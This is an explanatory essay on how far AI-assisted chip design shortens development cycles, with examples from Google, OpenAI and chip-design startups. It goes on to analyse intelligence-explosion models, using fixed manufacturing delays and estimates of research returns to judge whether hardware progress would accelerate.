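If each chip takes 30 months to develop, a company can release one every year by keeping an average of 2.5 projects going at once. If faster design cut development to 21 months, the company could keep the same schedule with an average of 1.75 projects, or keep 2.5 going and release a chip about every eight months. Adding teams also lets a company release chips more often, but each chip still takes just as long to develop.

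Frequent releases are useful to a buyer who wants the newest chip, but less so if the chip's purpose keeps changing. Huxiu points out that companies have to predict what AI models will need years in advance, and that a new kind of model sometimes appears before the chip is ready. A chip that took 30 months is based on a 30-month-old prediction, even if another chip came out last year.

Release dates can be a misleading guide to design schedules. Google's TPU v5e, v5p and Trillium taped out at intervals of exactly 13 months, but Google announced them to customers in August 2023, December 2023 and May 2024, only four and five months apart. The interval between tape-outs did not shorten even though Google used more AlphaChip layouts in each successive chip. Two intervals are too few to show that AlphaChip saved no time, especially as Google may have used any time saved to improve the chips.

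Over a longer period, the intervals have varied too much to show a trend. Google began using its first TPU in 2015 and announced the seventh generation in 2025. The gaps between generations ranged from one to three years and averaged 20 months.

Other companies are designing more chips without hiring to match. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year. He said this was because chips had become more specialised. If each chip still takes 18 months, such a company has six or more projects in progress instead of one. This may be partly why so many projects are late.

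### The compressed projects of 2026

Huxiu says that AI is cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year, and cites Jalapeño's nine months. Even the longer count of 16 months may leave out some early work, because Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Broadcom had already worked together for more than 18 months, or since at least April 2024.

Besides AI, the project had Broadcom's experience, a large budget and a very strong team. Shan and colleagues say the AI chip programmes at Meta and Microsoft started much earlier but have not got off the ground. Both companies have also had access to capable language models, so AI alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

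Jalapeño's period after tape-out was not unusually short. NVIDIA's Rubin taped out one month earlier and began shipping in August 2026, whereas OpenAI planned to first deploy Jalapeño at the end of the year. OpenAI lacks NVIDIA's long experience with such chips, but we would expect no unusual speed after tape-out if the time was saved in design.

OpenAI is also overlapping its projects. In August, before it had deployed any Jalapeño chips, it described its second generation as "deep in development" and its third as taking shape. Because of this overlap, a one-year gap between the first and second chips would be weak evidence of how fast OpenAI designed the second. The time from the start of the second project would be a more useful measure.

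Nuvacore's saving of 4 to 10 months in early research would be large for a single stage. But its first processor is still in development, so it is too early to tell whether the whole project will be shorter. Fixing an architectural mistake that a longer study would have caught could use up the time saved.

The startup Cognichip makes an even larger claim. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, its software cuts design time from months to days by automating labour-intensive tasks. If those tasks used to take six months and now take six days, a 30-month generation would shrink to about 24 months. That saving would be considerable, but it rests on a vendor's claim about tasks, not a measurement of a finished project.

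### Gains that do not show in the calendar

Engineers can use faster tools to try more designs before the same deadline, which would improve the chip's efficiency but not its release date. Cognichip's software develops and evaluates several architectures, and engineers then pick one. Suppose the possible architectures differ in efficiency, measured as work per watt, with a standard deviation of 10%. The best of two would on average be about 6% better than a typical one, and the best of ten about 15% better.

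This only works if the early estimates are good enough to identify the best design. Huxiu notes that a circuit that looks better after synthesis is often no better after placement and routing, and that finding this out can take days. Ten rough estimates may therefore be less useful than three careful ones.

Companies can also use AI to design the same chip with fewer people. ChipAgents, a company that sells AI agents for chip design, says verification takes about 60% of engineering time and RTL design takes 25%. If AI halved both, a project would need about 42% less labour. Halving the 12 to 14 months spent on RTL and verification would shorten a two-year design cycle by about 27%. The labour saving is larger because many people work on these stages at once.

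An expert told Huxiu that the chipmaker Analog Devices pays ChipAgents a fixed $5 million a year for its agents, plus usage charges that may grow to about $20 million. At $400,000 per engineer, including overheads, $25 million would pay for around 60 engineers, so the agents would have to do more useful work than those engineers to save money. But companies that cannot find enough engineers may pay for agents anyway, and Chen and colleagues stress that hardware designers are much scarcer than software developers.

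Lower design costs could have their largest effect on chips that nobody would otherwise make. Suppose a company spends $400 million designing a leading-edge chip and $30 million on masks, and earns $1,000 per chip after manufacturing costs. It would have to sell 430,000 chips to break even. If AI cut the design cost by 90%, the company would have to sell only 70,000, which could make a specialised chip for a single industry worthwhile.

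Even if design were free, a company would have to sell 30,000 chips to cover the cost of the masks. On an older process, where a mask set costs perhaps $2 million, the minimum would be 2,000. The smallest markets are therefore more likely to get custom chips on older processes than on the newest ones.

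## Would better computers keep speeding up the design of their successors?

Better computers could keep reducing the time needed to design their successors, but the time between generations would stop falling once manufacturing took up nearly all of it. So far, faster computers have done little to speed up chip development because people have done most of the research. Published estimates suggest that hardware progress would probably accelerate for a while if AI took over that research, but they are based on a simple model and on decades in which people did the research.

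### Each doubling takes half as long as the last

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

If computing speeds double every two years, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) asks in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" In the next lines, which Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, he restates the two years as two years of work, and then as two years as the researchers experience them. An AI researcher on a computer twice as fast does two years of work in one, so the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The philosopher Toby Ord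 credits this series to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985 (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

Let *S* be the total time for all the doublings. Every term after the first is half of the one before it, so the terms after the first add up to half of *S*:

*S* = 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 + *S*/2

This gives *S* = 4. On these assumptions, computers would double in speed infinitely many times within four years.

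The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the total time can be finite even if speeds do not double with each generation. If the machines of generation *n* are *n*² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 2/4, 2/9 years and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If the machines are only *n* times as fast, the generations take 2, 2/2, 2/3 years and so on, and the total grows without limit, reaching 15 years after a thousand generations.

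Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The infinity mainly shows that the model must fail before the four years are up, and the model's most obvious omission is manufacturing.

### Adding a fixed delay

Suppose every generation also needs a fixed time *F* that faster thinking cannot shorten. The interval before generation *n* is then

*F* + 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ years

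Masks, wafers and packaging took about six months for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, so *F* = 0.5 is a reasonable example.

| Generation | Design time (years) | Interval with the delay (years) | Total time with the delay (years) | Total time without it (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 5.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
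| 10 | 0.004 | 0.504 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

The interval between generations falls from 30 months to six and stays there. That is still a large change, since ten generations would take 25 years at 30 months each. But after the first few generations, progress is exponential again, with one doubling every six months.

Bigger improvements in each generation would not remove this limit on the time between generations. Ord proves that if generation times have a minimum, a quantity cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation adds. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. One path he finds plausible begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI takes over, settles into a faster exponential and eventually levels off.

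### Why half a century of feedback did not speed things up

IBM was already using computers to help design their successors in 1958. Chip density doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. If better computers were enough to keep speeding up chip design, the time between doublings should have become shorter.

A feedback loop does not have to cause acceleration. Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, gives a simple example in *SingularityisNear Appendix*. He assumes that the speed of computers is proportional to the world's knowledge *W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the speed of computers. Together these give

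d*W*/d*t* = *c* × *W*

where *c* is a constant. The solution is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil believes the real loop was stronger than this, because by his figures computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by the time he was writing. But companies were also spending more and more on research, which could explain the change without any help from the computers.

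Yudkowsky answers the historical objection in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by imagining that Intel's engineers had used computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guesses that chip speeds would have taken 19 or 17 months to double, respectively, instead of 18, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about 100 times as fast, so by his guess, that increase would have made research only about 6% faster.

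He had no inside knowledge of Intel, so the number is only an illustration, but the explanation is consistent with how much of the work people still did. The historical record gives good reason to think that faster tools are not enough, though it is weak evidence about what would happen if computers replaced the researchers.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law also needed more and more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their measure is

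research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

Doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, so equipment bought for research counts as extra researchers. The growth rate stayed the same while this number rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as 6.8% a year, which means productivity halved about every ten years.

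Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* criticizes treating every doubling of chip density as equal progress. It points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense as in 1970. Doubling that density adds 32 million times as much as the first doubling did, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. Measured by the density added per researcher, productivity rose almost two-million-fold. The industry's own figures for designer productivity rose for a similar reason, since they are measured in gates per engineer.

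Both measures are valid, but percentage growth is the right one here because the argument for compounding depends on how long the next doubling takes.

A second problem is that chip companies also research things other than density, such as better circuits and lower power consumption. If a growing share of the money went to these, the measure overstates how much harder it became to raise density. On the other hand, density has recently grown much more slowly than the measure assumes. TSMC's 2 nm process came three years after its 3 nm process and may be only 15% denser. At the pace of Moore's law, density would have nearly tripled in that time.

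### When does growth accelerate?

Economists combine these effects in one equation:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, such as chip density or the amount of computing that a dollar buys.
- *R* is research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures what extra researchers add. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With a lower value they duplicate some of each other's work.
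- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.2, each doubling of *A* makes the next one take 15% more research.
- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If AI does all the research and runs on the chips it improves, the amount of research, *R*, rises in proportion to chip performance, *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

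The history of Moore's law gives a rough estimate for hardware. For growth to stay constant, the rise in effort must cancel the growing difficulty, so λ × 6.8% = β × 35%. The ratio λ/β is therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1. This implies that automated research would speed up much faster than the difficulty grows. Economists often cite the same results, from Bloom and colleagues, as a reason to expect slower progress, which is reasonable while people do the research. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the next doubling would need 15% more work from researchers who were twice as fast, so it would take 57% as long. The series of doubling times would add up to 4.7 years instead of 4.

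With the same values in the equation, growth slows unless each doubling of computing speed raises research effort by at least 15%. The old feedback was too weak to do this. Yudkowsky guesses that the computers on engineers' desks raised research effort by less than 1% per doubling. Companies made up the difference by hiring.

Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, reach a similar estimate and then adjust it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, write *r* for the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles, which corresponds to λ/β. They proceed as follows:

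1. Past data on computing per dollar give *r* ≈ 5 for all inputs to hardware research.
2. AI would supply only the thinking. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, *r* falls to 3.
3. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI researchers, which might double *r* to 6.
4. Progress gets harder as the easier ideas run out, so they reduce *r* to about 4.

They lower *r* somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits, but still expect it to be well above 1. The third step affects the estimate most and has the least support, since it assumes that a better language model is also a better semiconductor researcher by a known amount. Even without that step, *r* would start at 3. They estimate about a 65% chance that automated chip research alone would make progress accelerate, and describe the analysis as a rough research note.

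The corresponding estimates for AI software are lower. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, though the uncertainty range for one of them extends down to 0.38. Hardware research therefore seems to bring better returns than software research, but there is a delay before anyone can use its results.

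### Software, chip technology and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops in which AI could improve AI. The last column of the table shows how much each loop could multiply "effective compute" before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts a more efficient program as extra hardware.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Possible improvement |
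|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

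The estimate for chip production is the highest because doubling the number of robots could double the number they build. If the robots also got slightly better at building, output would more than double. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first and production last, with each loop adding to the earlier ones. They give software and chip technology together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together a 90% chance. These percentages are their judgement and exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

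The chip-technology loop includes jobs that take very different amounts of time. A factory can start printing a new circuit design within weeks, but Ord estimates that the loop for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography takes decades. Faster circuit design could therefore use up the improvements possible on one manufacturing process long before the next was ready. Davidson and colleagues reply that the slowest jobs contribute only part of the progress, and that AI would find ways to shorten them.

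They also suggest that the loops might eventually run fast enough to double effective compute in about a day. They base this partly on fruit flies, which each have a small brain and can double in number that quickly, though they acknowledge that nobody can load a program into a fly's brain. The comparison shows that no law of nature forbids such speeds, but it doesn't predict how fast chip factories will expand computing power.

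Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the connections between research sectors and include the extra research funding that comes from higher output. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection applies here too, because the equations behind such models let each improvement speed up further research immediately, whereas a chip has to be built before it can help.

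### Limits, experiments, money and factories

Physical limits allow acceleration but could end it early. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the current type of chip could improve about a hundredfold, which is fewer than seven doublings. Those would take about 13 years at one doubling every two years, but little more than three years at one every six months. Their larger figure, a millionfold improvement or 20 doublings, assumes that engineers approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that an ordinary computer needs to erase one bit. That would require technology that nobody has built yet.

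Experiments are a more immediate obstacle. When Davidson and colleagues multiply *r* by 60%, they treat thinking as a partial substitute for equipment. Ten times as much thinking in the same laboratories would then be equivalent to about four times as much research overall. But if every new idea needs its own test wafer and the laboratory is already busy, ten times as many ideas may add very little. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, because good researchers choose better experiments. A cleverer team might have needed less than the two years Intel spent finding out why its new gate insulators performed poorly, but it would still have had to make the samples.

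Better simulation could replace some of these experiments, although a faster computer cannot supply the measurements that simulations of new materials often lack.

Ord points out that Moore's law has needed growing amounts of capital as well as labour. AI might make researchers' time very cheap without making lithography machines or clean rooms any cheaper. In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth funds this equipment, but a company has to sell the improved chips first.

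Factory capacity also limits how much a better design helps. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and can buy another 100,000 over the next year. Its total computing power would double if the new chips used the old design and triple if they used one that was twice as fast. Doubling the speed of the design therefore raises the final total by only half, and that gain arrives over the course of the year. Davidson and colleagues use 12 months as a rough estimate of how long the industry takes to make as many AI chips as already exist.

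Together, these obstacles make a long acceleration in hardware much less likely than the estimates of *r* alone would suggest, although none of them shows that the loop cannot work.

### Better algorithms between chip generations

AI has recently improved mostly through better algorithms, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kaplan adds that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that better training methods can bring a model to a higher level with the same amount of computing or less, 自由時報 reports in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

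This weakens the claim that AI must wait for better chips to improve. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, which amounts to a hundredfold gain over a 30-month chip generation. An AI system that designs chips could therefore make several large improvements before its next chip arrives, and design time could fall faster than in the series that starts at two years and keeps halving. The interval between generations would approach the fixed delay sooner but still could not fall below it.

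Hardware still matters to software research. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for it, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. Without more chips, a company would never see most of that gain. It is therefore hard to say how much of the recent progress would have happened on the old hardware. Davidson thinks the problem is small if companies measure their algorithms every few months, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

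### The companies trying to close the loop

Google has come closest to having each generation of its computers help design the next. AlphaChip laid out parts of the Trillium processor, on which Google trained its Gemini 2.0 language models. The AlphaEvolve system then used those models to edit a circuit for a later processor. AlphaEvolve also made one part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

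Each step in this chain exists, but the gains are small, and people did most of the work at every stage. More than two and a half years passed between Trillium's tape-out and Google's report on the edited circuit, and the processor containing that circuit was still to come.

OpenAI has completed less of the loop, although its models made larger changes to the circuits. Jalapeño could eventually run the agents that work on its successors. But OpenAI was far into designing the second generation before it deployed any of the first, so most of that work must have relied on other companies' chips.

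Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. The company's sole aim is to have AI design better chips and use those chips to train better AI, which would then design the next ones. It announced $35 million of funding in December 2025 and another $300 million a month later, at a valuation of $4 billion.

Ricursive intends to automate much more of the design process than macro placement. Investors take the plan seriously, but the founders' main technical evidence for it is still AlphaChip. Even if Ricursive succeeds, it will depend on the same foundries as everyone else and have to wait for production slots.
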